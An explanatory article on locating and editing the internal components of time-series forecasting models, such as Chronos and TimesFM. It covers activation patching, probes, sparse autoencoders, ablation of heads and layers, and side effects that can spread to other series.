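# Editing forecasting models through their internal components, and the risks to reliability

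## What does it mean to edit a circuit in a forecasting model?

A forecasting model takes the recent history of some quantity, such as hourly electricity demand, and predicts its next values. The history is called the context, and the future steps to be predicted are called the horizon. For a long time, forecasters fitted a separate model to each series or dataset. In the last few years, time-series foundation models have spread. These are networks pretrained on many series that can forecast new ones without further training, and they are usually transformers, like those behind large language models. Well-known examples are Chronos from Amazon, TimesFM from Google, Moirai from Salesforce and Toto from Datadog.

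Editing a circuit in a forecasting model means finding the parts of the trained network that cause a mistake and changing only those, instead of retraining the model. A user can often describe the mistake in a sentence, such as that the forecast copies an old stretch of the context or flattens out while demand is plainly growing. "Circuit" is too strong a word for most of what researchers have edited in forecasting models so far.

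### One series through the network

Take a city whose hourly load averages 500 megawatts, with a standard deviation of 100. Ansari, Shchur and colleagues (2025), in *Chronos-2*, describe what happens to such a series in Amazon's model. Scaling comes first. The model subtracts the mean μ from each value v, divides by the standard deviation σ, and applies an inverse hyperbolic sine:

sinh⁻¹((v − μ) / σ)

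A reading of 700 megawatts, two standard deviations above the mean, becomes 1.44, while an extreme reading of 1,500 megawatts, ten standard deviations above the mean, becomes only 3.00. This transformation shrinks outliers and puts readings from a city and a corner shop on roughly the same scale before they enter the network.

The model then cuts the scaled series into patches, which are short, non-overlapping runs of consecutive values. *Toto 2.0* (Khwaja, Lettieri and colleagues, 2026) and *TimesFM-3* (Jain and Sen, 2026) both use 32 steps per patch, so a context of 2,048 hourly values makes 64 patches. A small network turns each patch into a long vector. The first Chronos instead sorted each value into one of 4,096 bins and treated the bins as words, or tokens.

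The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each containing attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block. An attention head moves information between patches. To update a patch, it computes a query vector for that patch and a key and a value vector for every patch it can draw on. The better a key matches the query, the more weight its value gets, and the head outputs the weighted sum of the values. Bao, Vattikuti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Universal Redundancies in Time Series Foundation Models* that this closely resembles kernel regression, an old statistical method that predicts by averaging past cases, with more weight on the most similar ones. One head may put nearly all its weight on a single stretch of the past, while another may spread it so widely that its output is little more than an average. The MLP block transforms each patch's vector separately.

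Heads and MLP blocks do not overwrite the vectors. They add to them. The running sum is the residual stream, and leaving out some normalisation, one layer does this:

H(ℓ) = H(ℓ−1) + A(ℓ) + M(ℓ)

Here H(ℓ) is the stream after layer ℓ, A(ℓ) is the combined output of that layer's heads, and M(ℓ) is the output of its MLP block. Chronos and Chronos-Bolt, which have a separate encoder, add a third term in the decoder for attention to the encoded context. The numbers a layer produces while processing one input are its activations, or hidden state. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, explain that the addition matters because it lets researchers single out what one head or block contributed without interpreting the whole network at once. But every later layer takes the sum as its input, so changing one term also changes what the later layers compute.

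At the end, the model maps the stream to forecasts and undoes the scaling. Chronos-2 gives 21 quantiles for every future step, from 1% to 99%. If the 90% quantile for tomorrow's load at noon is 620 megawatts, the model forecasts a 90% chance that the load will be below that. TimesFM-3 gives nine quantiles, from 10% to 90%, and its point forecast is the median, as *Foundation or Formula?* (2026) notes. TimesFM-3 predicts the whole horizon in one pass. Chronos-Bolt by default predicts 64 steps, appends them to the context and continues from there, according to *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026). In such a model, an edit that changes the first block of a long forecast also changes the input to the next block.

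### Scoring a forecast

Checking whether an edit helped requires an error score. Suppose a model forecasts loads of 510 and 500 megawatts for two hours, and the actual loads are 500 and 520. The errors are 10 and 20 megawatts. Mean squared error (MSE) averages their squares, which gives (100 + 400) / 2 = 250. Squaring gives large errors much more weight. MSE also depends on the scale of the data, so averaging it across a city and a corner shop isn't meaningful.

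The mean absolute scaled error (MASE) deals with that by dividing the model's average absolute miss, here 15, by the average absolute miss of a naive rule, such as "same as this hour yesterday", over the context. If the naive rule missed by 30 on average, MASE is 0.5. A value of 1 means the model's average miss equals the rule's.

Neither score looks at the uncertainty around the forecast. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) does. For a predicted distribution F and an outcome y it is

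CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1[z ≥ y])² dz

where the bracket is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. It also equals twice the average pinball loss over all quantile levels, which is handier for models that output quantiles. Khwaja and colleagues train Toto 2.0 on this loss. For level τ and predicted quantile q it is

(y − q)(τ − 1[y < q])

In the second hour, the outcome is 520. If the model's 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles are 480, 500 and 530, the three losses are 4, 10 and 1. Doubling their average of 5 gives a rough CRPS of 10 megawatts. If the median stays at 500 but the outer quantiles widen to 420 and 600, the score rises to about 18.7. If they narrow to 498 and 502, it rises to about 18.9. The point forecast is 500 in all three cases, so its MASE is the same. An edit can therefore damage a model's uncertainty estimates while its point errors still look fine, or do the reverse. When Bao and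 colleagues removed 28% of the heads and six MLP blocks from Chronos-Bolt, its average MASE on GIFT-Eval, a standard forecasting benchmark, rose by 4.2% and its CRPS by only 0.2%.

### Components and circuits

A component is any part of the network that a researcher can target separately: a head, an MLP block, a layer, or a feature learned by a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that rewrites activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. A circuit is a set of connected components that interventions have shown to carry out a particular behaviour. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) represents the transformer as a graph, with heads and MLP blocks as nodes and an edge wherever one node takes as input what another has added to the residual stream. A circuit is then a part of this graph. Researchers usually look for circuits by activation patching,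 copying an activation from one run into another and measuring how much the output changes.

Finding a candidate circuit is easier than verifying it. A circuit should be faithful, meaning that it reproduces the behaviour when the rest of the model is disabled. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for this work, treats faithfulness as the final test. A circuit should also be complete, including everything the behaviour depends on, and minimal, including nothing else. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), a study of language models, kept a specified set of attention heads and replaced the output of all the others with reference values. A circuit of 79 heads preserved about 60% of the margin under study. It took 189 heads to match and then exceed the intact model, which is much larger than the small subnetwork that the word "circuit" suggests. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026) applied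 the same three criteria to a transformer that fits formulas to numerical data, a task closer to forecasting but still not forecasting itself.

In most studies of editing forecasting models, researchers edit components they have located but have not verified a whole circuit. In March 2026, *Dissecting Chronos* (2026) identified only one earlier mechanistic analysis of a time-series transformer, and that was of a small custom classifier. The count is too low because researchers were already steering forecasters in 2024, but they started from properties such as trend and periodicity and did not trace circuits. Bao and colleagues came closer to tracing a circuit by finding individual heads in Chronos whose removal can stop the model from copying its context. This shows that such a head matters for copying, but not which other components take part or what else the head does, and both affect whether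 removing it is safe.

### Three kinds of internal edit

The crudest edit is to remove a component, which is called ablation. Its term in the residual sum is set to zero, or to its average over many inputs, and the rest of the network runs as usual. In experiments, ablation is a switch in the code that can be turned off to restore the original model, while deleting the component makes the change permanent. Either way, the edit affects every forecast made while the component is removed. The loss of accuracy can be modest. In tests by Bao and colleagues, removing 28% of the heads and two MLP blocks from TimesFM 2.5 raised its MASE on GIFT-Eval by about 6%.

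Steering leaves all the components in place and changes the activations as they pass. In its simplest form the editor adds a vector s, at some strength α, to the hidden state h of a chosen layer:

h′ = h + αs

*Exploring Representations and Interventions in Time Series Foundation Models* (2024) did this with Chronos and with MOMENT, another foundation model, to get a periodic or rising forecast from a constant series. The weights don't change and the effect ends with the run, so an operator can steer one series but not the next. Steering every series, however, changes every forecast, just as a lasting edit would.

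The third kind rewrites the weights themselves, replacing W with W + ΔW at selected places and without ordinary retraining. This lasts until somebody reverses it, and every later forecast runs through the new weights. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *HypoLoop*, choose the change by minimising a sum of three terms:

error on new observations + γ · (size of the weight change)² + λ · (change in reference forecasts)²

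The last term is meant to protect predictions that should not change, and λ sets how strongly it does so. It can protect only what the reference inputs represent. Three of the 22 tasks in the study are ordinary time-series forecasts, of building load, wind power and air pollution. On these, the best variant for each task improved on the strongest competing method by between 0 and 2.1%. The forecasters were DLinear and NLinear, simple linear models with no attention heads, so the result provides evidence about small weight changes but hardly any about circuits in transformers.

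### The alternatives

Retraining also rewrites weights, often all of them, by fitting the model to fresh examples. It needs data and computing time, and it has its own side effects. *Forecasting Associations, Not Interventions* (2026) retrained Chronos-2 to correct how it estimates the effect of an outside variable on a series. One version cut the measured gap by about two thirds, but raised forecast error (MASE) by 32% on average on 200 hourly series from the M4 forecasting competition, even though its training had mixed real series back in. Another version roughly halved the gap and raised MASE by only about 1%, so a large increase in error is not inevitable.

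Other methods leave the network alone and work on what comes out of it. AdapTS, which Lee, Toner and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Lightweight Online Adaption for Time Series Foundation Model Forecasts*, fits a small linear forecaster to the data as they arrive and blends the two predictions:

final forecast = w · (foundation model) + (1 − w) · (linear forecaster)

The weight w moves towards whichever of the two has had the smaller losses. Lee and colleagues chose this over updating the big model online because online updates take a lot of computation and can make a network lose what it learned earlier. Two newer methods take a similar approach. *ECHO* (2026) uses similar past cases to correct forecasts from a frozen TimesFM 2.5, and *RACE* (2026) adapts the forecasts of four frozen models.

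*Expert-Guided Forecast Editing for Time-Series Foundation Models* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes DEFT, a method for revising a single finished forecast. DEFT takes candidate futures from the frozen model, splits each into a smooth trend and a seasonal remainder, recombines the pieces and asks an expert to score the results. It then searches around the best pieces and returns the highest-scoring forecast it has found. With TimesFM, DEFT reduced MASE by about 16%. But the "expert" in those benchmark tests was a program that computed its scores from the true future, so a human analyst would probably do worse.

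One reason to edit a model internally is that it takes less ongoing work. DEFT needs an expert's scores again for each new forecast, and AdapTS needs a stream of outcomes to learn from, while a good internal edit is made once and adds little or nothing to the work of running the model. It can also remove the source of a fault. If one head produces the copying, removing it should stop the copying even in series that nobody has checked yet, whereas a correction to the output has to catch each case. That argument depends on the head doing little else, which studies of single components usually have not established.

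### One repair, thousands of series

Suppose new data centres increase the city's load every month, but the model keeps forecasting a flat load. An engineer finds a layer that affects trend and changes some of its weights, and the model now correctly forecasts the increase. The utility uses the same weights to forecast load at thousands of other meters, including one at a school where load rises through September and then levels off. The edited model may forecast that the school's load will keep rising after it has levelled off.

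Foundation models extend the problem beyond one utility. A longer version of *Chronos-2* (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2026) used a single pretrained model of 120 million parameters to forecast respiratory infections in 31 European countries, 110 groups of German consumer prices and the flow of rivers in 1,582 catchments. The engineer could keep an edited copy for the city alone, or steer the model only when it forecasts the city's series, but someone would then have to decide which series get the edit and revisit that decision as the series change.

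The change the engineer wanted is the target effect, and every other change is a non-target effect. An edit is specific to the extent that it avoids non-target effects. Suppose an edit lowers the city's MASE from 1.2 to 0.6 but raises the MASE of each of 2,000 other series from 1.00 to 1.01. Testing only the city would show the error cut in half and miss that the average error over all the series rose by about 1%. The average can also hide a large non-target effect. If the edit raises one series' MASE from 1 to 5 and changes nothing else, the average over 2,000 series rises by only 0.002.

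## How are the components behind a forecast located?

Engineers have to find the layer behind a flat forecast before they can change it. Activation patching is the most direct method because it measures a component's effect on the forecast. Probes and sparse autoencoders start from what the activations contain, which is easier to misread.

### Restoring one activation

Patching takes three runs of the same model.

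1. In the clean run, the model receives the real history. The researcher saves its activations and records the forecast error, E_clean.
2. In the corrupted run, the model receives a damaged version of the history, and the error rises to E_corrupt.
3. In the patched run, the model receives the damaged history again, but the researcher overwrites one activation with the value saved from the clean run. The later layers carry on from there, and the error is now E_patched.

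With language models, researchers usually measure how far a patch shifts the model's preference between two possible next words. A forecast is a row of numbers with no such pair of answers, so a natural measure is the share of the damage that the patch undoes:

restored share = (E_corrupt − E_patched) / (E_corrupt − E_clean)

Suppose the error is 2 on the real history, 10 on the corrupted one, and 4 after the researcher restores the output of one MLP block. The corruption added 8 to the error and the patch removed 6, so the restored share is 0.75. A share of 0 means that the patch did nothing, and a negative share means that it made the forecast worse. If the corruption barely hurts the forecast, the denominator is close to zero and the share means very little.

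Kim and Kim (2026), in *Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers*, ran this test on PatchTST, a small forecasting transformer that researchers train separately for each dataset. They cut each 336-step history into 21 chunks of 16 steps and shuffled the chunks, which keeps every value but destroys the order. For each dataset they used 100 stretches of test data and three trained copies of the model. They reported the error recovered, and dividing it by the damage gives these shares for layer 1:

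| Dataset | Damage (rise in MSE) | Restored by attention | Restored by the MLP block |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETTm1 | 1.129 | 20% | 42% |
| ETTm2 | 0.100 | 22% | 42% |
| ETTh1 | 0.637 | 1% | 32% |
| Weather | 0.112 | 32% | 27% |
| Traffic | 1.071 | 10% | 24% |

The ETT datasets contain load and temperature readings from electricity transformers. The MLP column overstates the MLP blocks' own contribution because each block takes attention's output as part of its input. Its saved output already reflects clean attention, so restoring it also restores some of attention's effect. Kim and Kim therefore treat only attention's recovery as informative. That recovery is easier to interpret as a share of the total damage than as a raw MSE. On ETTm2, attention recovered an MSE of 0.022 out of 0.100, or about 22%.

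Which components the test can find depends on how the input is corrupted. Shuffling chunks of a series doesn't change its average level, so restoring a component that sets the forecast's level could have no effect, even if that component is essential. Adding a spike to the series, or a shift halfway through its history, would reveal other components.

Restoring a single component can also be unreliable in deeper layers. By layer 3, the residual stream in the corrupted run has drifted far from the clean one, and a clean activation may no longer be compatible with the activations around it. On the Electricity dataset, restoring the layer-3 MLP block made the forecast slightly worse. Restoring the entire residual stream at any layer makes all later computation match the clean run, so the test succeeds at every layer and can't show which one matters. This may be why *Causal Tracing and Parameter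 Editing on Time-Series Foundation Model* (Nagabhushan, 2026) found near-complete restoration at almost every layer of TimesFM 2.5, with only a diffuse peak among the MLP blocks.

Restored shares can sum to more or less than the whole, so a share of 0.75 does not mean 75% of the credit. Kalnāre, Kitharidis and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-based Time Series Classification*, patched a small classifier that identifies which of nine speakers pronounced a vowel. In one misclassified recording, restoring a single head raised the probability of the right speaker from 0.11 to 0.79, a gain of 0.68. Restoring the same head one time step at a time gave gains that summed to only 0.43, because part of the effect depended on restoring the time steps together. The separate gains from restoring each of that layer's eight heads sum to about 3.4, more than any probability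 can rise, because the heads could partly substitute for each other.

Researchers can also patch in the other direction, by putting a corrupted activation into a clean run. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), who developed CircuitKIT, describe this as the standard procedure for language models. It tests whether the component is necessary for the forecast, while restoring a clean activation tests whether the component is enough to repair it. If two heads do the same job, restoring either one may repair the forecast, yet damaging either one may do no harm because the other still works. An engineer who plans to stop a behaviour by removing a head therefore needs to check whether another head also produces it.

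Patching in large pretrained forecasters is still rare. *A Unified Scaling Law for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) describes an experiment that measures how a model's activations change when it receives 512 steps of history instead of only the last 96, averages that change over four series that follow the same rule, and transfers it to another series. The patch is applied after the sixth block to the last three tokens in TimesFM 2.5, and to six tokens in Chronos-2, where the layer had to be chosen separately. The patch reduced the part of TimesFM's error that depended on the rule, but when transferred directly it raised the rest of the error by more, so the total MSE got worse. Someone who looked only at the total would have concluded that these activations carried nothing useful about the rule.

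### What a probe can read

A linear probe tests a weaker claim. The researcher freezes the network, collects its activations h, and trains a linear map, Wh + b, to predict some property of the input, such as whether the series is rising. If the map predicts well on new data, the activations encode the property in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

Kim and Kim trained probes on PatchTST at three points: as each patch enters the network, after attention, and after the MLP block. Three of the properties they tested were a patch's variance, the roughness of its steps, and how evenly its power spreads over frequencies. For these, each probe had to place a patch in the right quarter of the range, so guessing would give 25% accuracy. On entry, probes classified these properties with 28% to 55% accuracy, depending on the dataset. Across eight datasets, the first layer's attention added 6.4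 percentage points on average, and its MLP block added 20.4. Probes detected whether a patch was rising with about 95% accuracy or higher before any layer had run. As a check, the researchers also trained probes on random labels, and these stayed at chance.

Probes also find different properties at different depths in foundation models. According to *On the Internal Semantics of Time-Series Foundation Models* (2025), simple properties are readable in the early layers of Chronos and MOMENT, while changes in variance become easier to read in deeper layers. All the tested properties were easier to read in Chronos than in MOMENT.

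None of this shows that the model uses the information the probe recovers. A patch's variance is a function of its 16 values, so the information is present before the first layer. Kim and Kim confirmed this with a more flexible probe, a small neural network, which performed as well before the first layer as it did after it. The first layer had only made the variance easier to recover, and later layers may or may not use it. Similarly, the day of the week could be perfectly recoverable from a model's activations when the series has no weekly pattern, and removing that information would not change the forecast.

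The obvious test of whether a forecast depends on a property is to erase the property and see whether the forecast gets worse. Kim and Kim tried this by training a probe, removing the directions it relied on, training another, and repeating until probes did little better than chance. On three datasets this removed between 33% and 94% of the 128 dimensions, yet some probes could still detect the property. Removing that much would disturb almost any forecast, so they compared the damage with the damage from erasing random labels in the same way. After they adjusted for how much each erasure removed, erasing the real property harmed the forecast more than erasing random labels in only six of nine cases, and they judged the test inconclusive.

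Clearer evidence comes from a language model, so it applies only indirectly to forecasting models. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe that reads whether Gemma-2-9B will answer "true" or "false". They ranked the model's internal features by how heavily the probe weighted them, and again by how sensitive the answer was to them. The top features on the two lists overlapped by only about 12%. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped up to 27% of the answers, compared with 6% for an equal number that ranked high only on the probe's list and 1% for random features.

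Probes can miss a component that matters a great deal to the forecast. On ETTm2, PatchTST's attention made the three properties only 0.2 percentage points more readable, but switching it off raised the forecast error by 11.4%, so attention was doing something the researchers hadn't tested for. Editing also requires a direction that changes a property in the forecast, and a direction that reads the property may not do so. *Dynamical Parameters* (2026) addresses this by deriving directions from the forecast's own sensitivity in nine foundation models.

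### Splitting activations into features

A probe can find only a property that someone has named in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts from the activations and produces its own list of features, which researchers then try to name. The version in most of the work on Chronos is called TopK. For an activation vector x it computes

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc, k)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The first line scores every feature in the dictionary against the activation, keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero. The second line rebuilds the activation from the features that were kept. Each feature has a direction, a column of W_dec, and its score in z sets how much of that direction to add. Training adjusts the matrices W and offsets b to make x̂ as close to x as possible. The two never match exactly, and the difference, e = x − x̂, is important.

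In *Dissecting Chronos*, Anurag Mishra trained SAEs at six points in Chronos-T5-Large, a model with 710 million parameters, 24 encoder blocks and 24 decoder blocks. The points were the outputs of encoder blocks 5, 11 and 23, the outputs of decoder blocks 11 and 23, and the output of the cross-attention in decoder block 11. Each activation at these points has 1,024 numbers, and the SAE reconstructed it using 64 of 8,192 learned features.

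Mishra labelled the features by comparing when they were active with known properties of synthetic series. Only 17% of the 49,152 features got a label. The last encoder block had the highest share, at 60%, and seasonality was the most common label there. In block 11, a quarter of the features got a label, and half of those labels were for upward level shifts. Such labels are somewhat suspect, because earlier work has found SAE features that seem interpretable even in untrained transformers.

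To find out which features mattered, Mishra removed them one at a time. Each time, Mishra set the feature's score to zero, rebuilt the activation from the remaining features, put it into the model and measured the rise in CRPS on ETT data. There were 392 of these ablations, all in the encoder. In a second test, Mishra removed features cumulatively, starting with those that contributed most, as measured by the size of their decoder directions.

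| Encoder block | Features removed singly | Median rise in CRPS | Largest rise | CRPS as removals accumulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 64 | 0.95 | 26.32 | 7.05 to 21.54 |
| 11 | 64 | 1.26 | 38.61 | 2.61 to 25.32 |
| 23 | 64 | 2.98 | 11.65 | 3.62 to 2.73 |
| 23, larger run | 200 | 2.37 | 2.44 | 3.59 to 3.58 |

All 392 single-feature removals made the forecast worse. Mishra concluded that every tested feature carries information that the model uses and cannot recover from the other features. Mishra also concluded that the most important features are in the middle of the encoder, where the model seems to detect abrupt changes.

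### A cost that may belong to the autoencoder

The last row of the table doesn't fit the claim about every feature. In the larger run, Mishra removed each of 200 features alone, and each removal raised CRPS by about 2.37, with a standard deviation of 0.03. Removing all 200 together changed CRPS only from 3.59 to 3.58, when it should have risen far more if the features carried separate information.

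A simple explanation is that most of the 2.37 has nothing to do with the removed feature. Mishra compared each ablated forecast with the forecast of the untouched model. But removing a feature involved two changes: the SAE's imperfect copy x̂ replaced the real activation, and then one feature disappeared from the copy. The measured rise is the sum of both:

rise = [CRPS(x̂) − CRPS(x)] + [CRPS(x̂ without the feature) − CRPS(x̂)]

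Here CRPS(x) is the model's score when it runs with activation x. The first bracket is the same for every feature. If it is about 2.37 and the second is close to zero, every removal will appear harmful by nearly the same amount, and removing 200 features together will do no further harm, which is the pattern in the table.

Mishra did not measure this, so it is an inference from the reported numbers. The starting values of the cumulative test support it. An untouched model should have the same CRPS each time it runs on the same data, apart from sampling noise, but the three smaller runs start at 7.05, 2.61 and 3.62. The first checkpoint had one feature removed, so these values include the effects of both the SAE's copy and that removal. On this reading, the untouched model's CRPS in the larger run was about 1.2, and inserting the SAE roughly tripled it.

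*Dissecting Chronos* reports no baseline run with the SAE in place and nothing removed. Liu and Xie (2026) use this baseline in *TSAE*, where they score a feature by comparing the forecast error without it to the error with the full SAE copy. As a control, they also subtract the feature's contribution directly from the original activation, which keeps the leftover e. Work on language models often takes a similar precaution. The ablations in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) and *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) both keep the SAE's error so that it isn't mistaken for the effect of a feature.

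The error introduced by an SAE's copy of the activations varies a lot. *TimeSAE*, which applies the method to MOMENT, reports an R² of 0.79, so the copy loses about a fifth of the variance in the activations. In PatchTST the effect on forecasts can be small. Liu and Xie found that a TopK SAE changed its ETTh1 forecasts by a mean square of about 1.1% of their variance, and their own design halved that. A threefold rise in CRPS would be far outside this range. Such a rise isn't impossible in a much larger model, where the decoder gets all its information about the history from the final encoder block, but the gap is a good reason to run the baseline before settling on this explanation.

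The finding about the middle of the encoder is better supported. Every point on a cumulative curve includes the SAE's copy, so the copy can't explain why CRPS at block 11 rose from 2.61 to 25.32 as 64 features were removed. The model seems to depend on something among those features. The highest figure for a single feature, 38.61, is less reliable. It exceeds the score after all 64 were removed, so either the effects partly cancel or the measurement is noisy. The smaller runs used 256 stretches of data and four sampled forecasts for each. At block 23, increasing these to 1,024 stretches and eight samples cut the largest rise from 11.65 to 2.44, but nobody reported a larger run at block 11.

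Mishra also suggested that removing features from the final block improves forecasts, perhaps because some features serve other kinds of data and interfere on ETT. But the improvement shrank from 0.89 in the smaller run to 0.01 in the larger one, so it is safer to conclude that those features weren't needed for ETT. They may well be needed for other series, and deleting them on this evidence would be risky for any dataset that Mishra didn't test.

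### Are features packed together?

SAEs became popular as a way to deal with superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by storing them in overlapping directions. One neuron then takes part in many unrelated patterns, and an edit meant for one feature also shifts the others that overlap with it. An SAE is supposed to separate these features, and *Finding the Zeitgeist in Time Series Foundation Models* reports features in pretrained forecasters that match coherent temporal patterns.

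Small forecasters may not have this problem. Yıldırım (2026), in *Superposition Is Not Necessary*, trained a single-layer PatchTST that came close to the published three-layer version on most benchmarks, though not on Traffic. Yıldırım then trained SAEs on the activations inside its MLP block, with dictionaries half, one and four times the size of the layer. If the layer had packed many features into few neurons, the largest dictionary should have preserved the forecasts much better than the smallest. The difference averaged 0.214% over eight benchmarks and four horizons. For the 96-step forecasts on ETTh1, 16 features did about as well as 128, and both left the error almost unchanged.

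Yıldırım also multiplied the ten most active features by five, which moved the forecasts by about 0.03 on average, on data scaled to a standard deviation of 1. The model may spread its computation over many features, or these features may have little effect on the forecast, however active they are. Yıldırım also cites features that never fired as evidence against superposition, which should leave few features unused even in a large dictionary. This evidence is weaker than the study's summary suggests, because such features made up at most 7% of the dictionary outside the Traffic dataset, where they reached 66%.

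Kim and Kim add that the result doesn't rule out features that the MLP block computes nonlinearly, and that removing the block raised the error in most of Yıldırım's settings. So the block usually improves the forecast, but it may not need overlapping features to do so. For a small model trained on one benchmark, an engineer might do just as well by testing neurons directly, without training an SAE first. That shortcut is much harder to justify in Chronos, because Chronos has to handle many kinds of series with one set of weights, and Yıldırım examined only one layer of one small architecture and none of its attention heads.

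### Which component does the work depends on the tokens

A component that matters in one forecaster may do a different job in the next. Kim and Kim showed this by changing PatchTST's patch length. With 16 steps per patch, as described above, the first layer's MLP block was mostly responsible for making variance and similar properties readable. With one step per patch, its contribution fell from 20.4 percentage points to 2.3, while attention's rose from 6.4 to 10.9. This is likely because an MLP block works on one token at a time and a single value has no variance, so attention has to bring several values together first. With two steps per patch, the MLP block was building such properties again.

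In iTransformer, another forecasting model, each token is the entire history of one variable, so attention compares variables instead of moments in time. The order reversed in this model, with 13.8 points for attention and 5.5 for the MLP block.

Removing components gave a similar ranking for these two architectures. PatchTST's error rose by an average of 35% without its MLP blocks and 16% without attention, while iTransformer's rose by 14% and 18%, respectively. For PatchTST with single-step patches, however, probing identified attention as more important, but removing the MLP blocks still increased error more. An increase in error after removal also does not show that a forecaster needs the component. When Kim and Kim trained PatchTST without attention from the start, its error was only 2% higher than the full model's. Redundancy can also hide a component's role, and Bao and colleagues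 found that foundation models tolerate the loss of entire layers.

Findings about a component located in one forecasting model may not apply to another. The first Chronos reads one value per token, while Chronos-2 reads patches, so a map of the components in one is a poor guide to the other, even though both come from the same developer. Kim and Kim tested no foundation models, and their probing method assumes that a model uses linear maps to turn values into vectors and vectors into forecasts, which not every foundation model does. SAE features are even harder to transfer. The feature whose removal did the most damage in Mishra's study, number 4616 at encoder block 11, is an entry in a dictionary trained on that block of that model, so another model does not have that feature to remove. Results also vary with the dataset, since attention restored 32% of the damage in the PatchTST trained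 on Weather but 1% in the one trained on ETTh1. An engineer who wants to repeat an edit in a new forecaster can reuse the tests, but has to run them again on that model and on the series it will forecast.

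## What happens when heads or layers are removed?

Removing a component is the simplest lasting edit, because the editor doesn't have to work out what to put in its place. Large forecasting models tolerate removals fairly well, and several can lose more than a quarter of their attention heads while their average error rises by only a few percent. Removing a head to fix a particular fault is riskier, because the same head may be producing good forecasts for other series.

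### Which layers a forecaster can lose

The broadest evidence comes from Bao and colleagues, who removed components from five pretrained forecasters. TimesFM 2.5 has 20 layers of 16 heads each, while Chronos, Chronos-Bolt, Toto 1.0 and Moirai 1.1 have 12 layers of 12 heads each. Bao and colleagues tested four of the models on GIFT-Eval. Its test set contains 144,000 series from seven domains and covers 97 combinations of dataset, sampling frequency and horizon. Chronos was too slow to run on GIFT-Eval, so they tested it on dysts, a collection of simulated chaotic systems. The public version of Chronos-Bolt was trained on GIFT-Eval data, so its scores may be inflated.

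To see which layers mattered, they zeroed whole layers and compared the new forecasts with the originals on about 2,000 stretches of data. They measured the change as 1 − ρ, where ρ is the rank correlation between the two forecasts over the first 64 steps. This score is 0 when the steps rank in the same order, from lowest to highest, in both forecasts. It doesn't measure changes in level, so a forecast of 10, 20, 30 that became 1, 2, 300 would still score 0.

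In all five models, removing middle layers changed the forecasts least, and removing the first or last layers changed them most. In TimesFM 2.5, removing every head in layer 10 left the forecast error (MASE) about the same on nearly all the datasets, while removing every head in layer 0 raised it by 25% or more on almost all of them.

The first layers matter because every later layer builds on their output. Bao and colleagues applied the Chronos decoder's final output step to the unfinished residual stream after each layer to get a forecast at each stage. The early layers produced several possible continuations, some of which did not join up with the history. The middle layers made similar small updates and left the probability spread over many values, and the last layer concentrated it on one continuation. On 117 stretches from chaotic systems, these intermediate forecasts did not improve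 through the middle layers. This is decent evidence that the middle layers are redundant, but the output step was trained to read only the last layer, so it could miss preparatory work in the middle ones.

They also estimated how many distinct directions the heads in each layer write in, and took the higher number in the middle layers as a further sign of redundancy. But by their definition, the number is highest when the heads' outputs are all different. The middle heads may therefore be dispensable, but they don't look like copies of one another.

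The pattern also depends on which components the editor removes. When Bao and colleagues removed only heads from Toto and kept the MLP blocks, the easiest layers to strip were 2, 9, 10 and 11 (counting from 0, so 11 is the last). In some models, late MLP blocks seem to matter more than late heads. Chronos-Bolt kept its accuracy after losing half its MLP blocks, while Toto was much more sensitive to losing them. Tolerance of whole missing layers is also surprising given *Dissecting Chronos*, where each of 392 feature removals raised the error. However, the autoencoder itself may have caused much of that rise.

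### Sharp and diffuse heads

Removing single heads requires some way of choosing them. Bao and colleagues start from their comparison of attention with kernel regression, in which closer past cases get more weight. If all the keys have the same length, the weight a head gives to key kᵢ for a query q is

wᵢ = exp(−‖q − kᵢ‖² / 2τ) / Σⱼ exp(−‖q − kⱼ‖² / 2τ)

where τ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. Suppose three past stretches lie at squared distances of 0, 4 and 16 from the query. With τ = 1, they get 88%, 12% and almost 0% of the weight, so the head's output is nearly a copy of the first stretch. With τ = 16, they get 40%, 35% and 24%, and the output is close to a plain average. Bao and colleagues call the first kind of head sharp and the second diffuse.

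In a real head, τ is a constant, √d, where d is the head's dimension, and the trained query and key matrices stretch or shrink the distances. The singular values σⱼ of their scaled product, M = W_Q W_Kᵀ / √d, measure how strongly M stretches vectors along its main directions. The kernel's width in direction j is 1/√σⱼ, so a large singular value makes the head more selective in that direction. Real keys also differ in length, which tilts the weights towards some keys by an amount that depends on the data.

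### Ranking heads without data

Bao and colleagues rank the heads in each layer by the stable rank of the query-key product. For a matrix A, this is the squared Frobenius norm (the sum of all squared singular values) over the squared spectral norm (the largest singular value, squared):

sr(A) = ‖A‖²_F / ‖A‖²₂ = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²

The singular values of a diagonal matrix with positive entries are the entries themselves, which makes two small examples easy:

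- diag(10, 1, 1) has stable rank (100 + 1 + 1) / 100 = 1.02.
- diag(10, 9, 8) has stable rank (100 + 81 + 64) / 100 = 2.45.

Both matrices have an ordinary rank of 3, but the first acts almost entirely along one direction. The hypothesis is that heads with a low stable rank compare stretches of history on a few features, so they tend to be sharp, while heads with a high stable rank smooth over everything and can be removed.

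Stable rank is only a rough guide to sharpness because it ignores scale. The matrix diag(0.1, 0.01, 0.01) also has a stable rank of 1.02, but its small singular values would give a very wide kernel and a diffuse head. Removing heads in descending order of stable rank worked better in several of the most removable layers, but Bao and colleagues found no consistent trend with depth. They attribute this to the tilt, which no ranking based on weights alone can account for.

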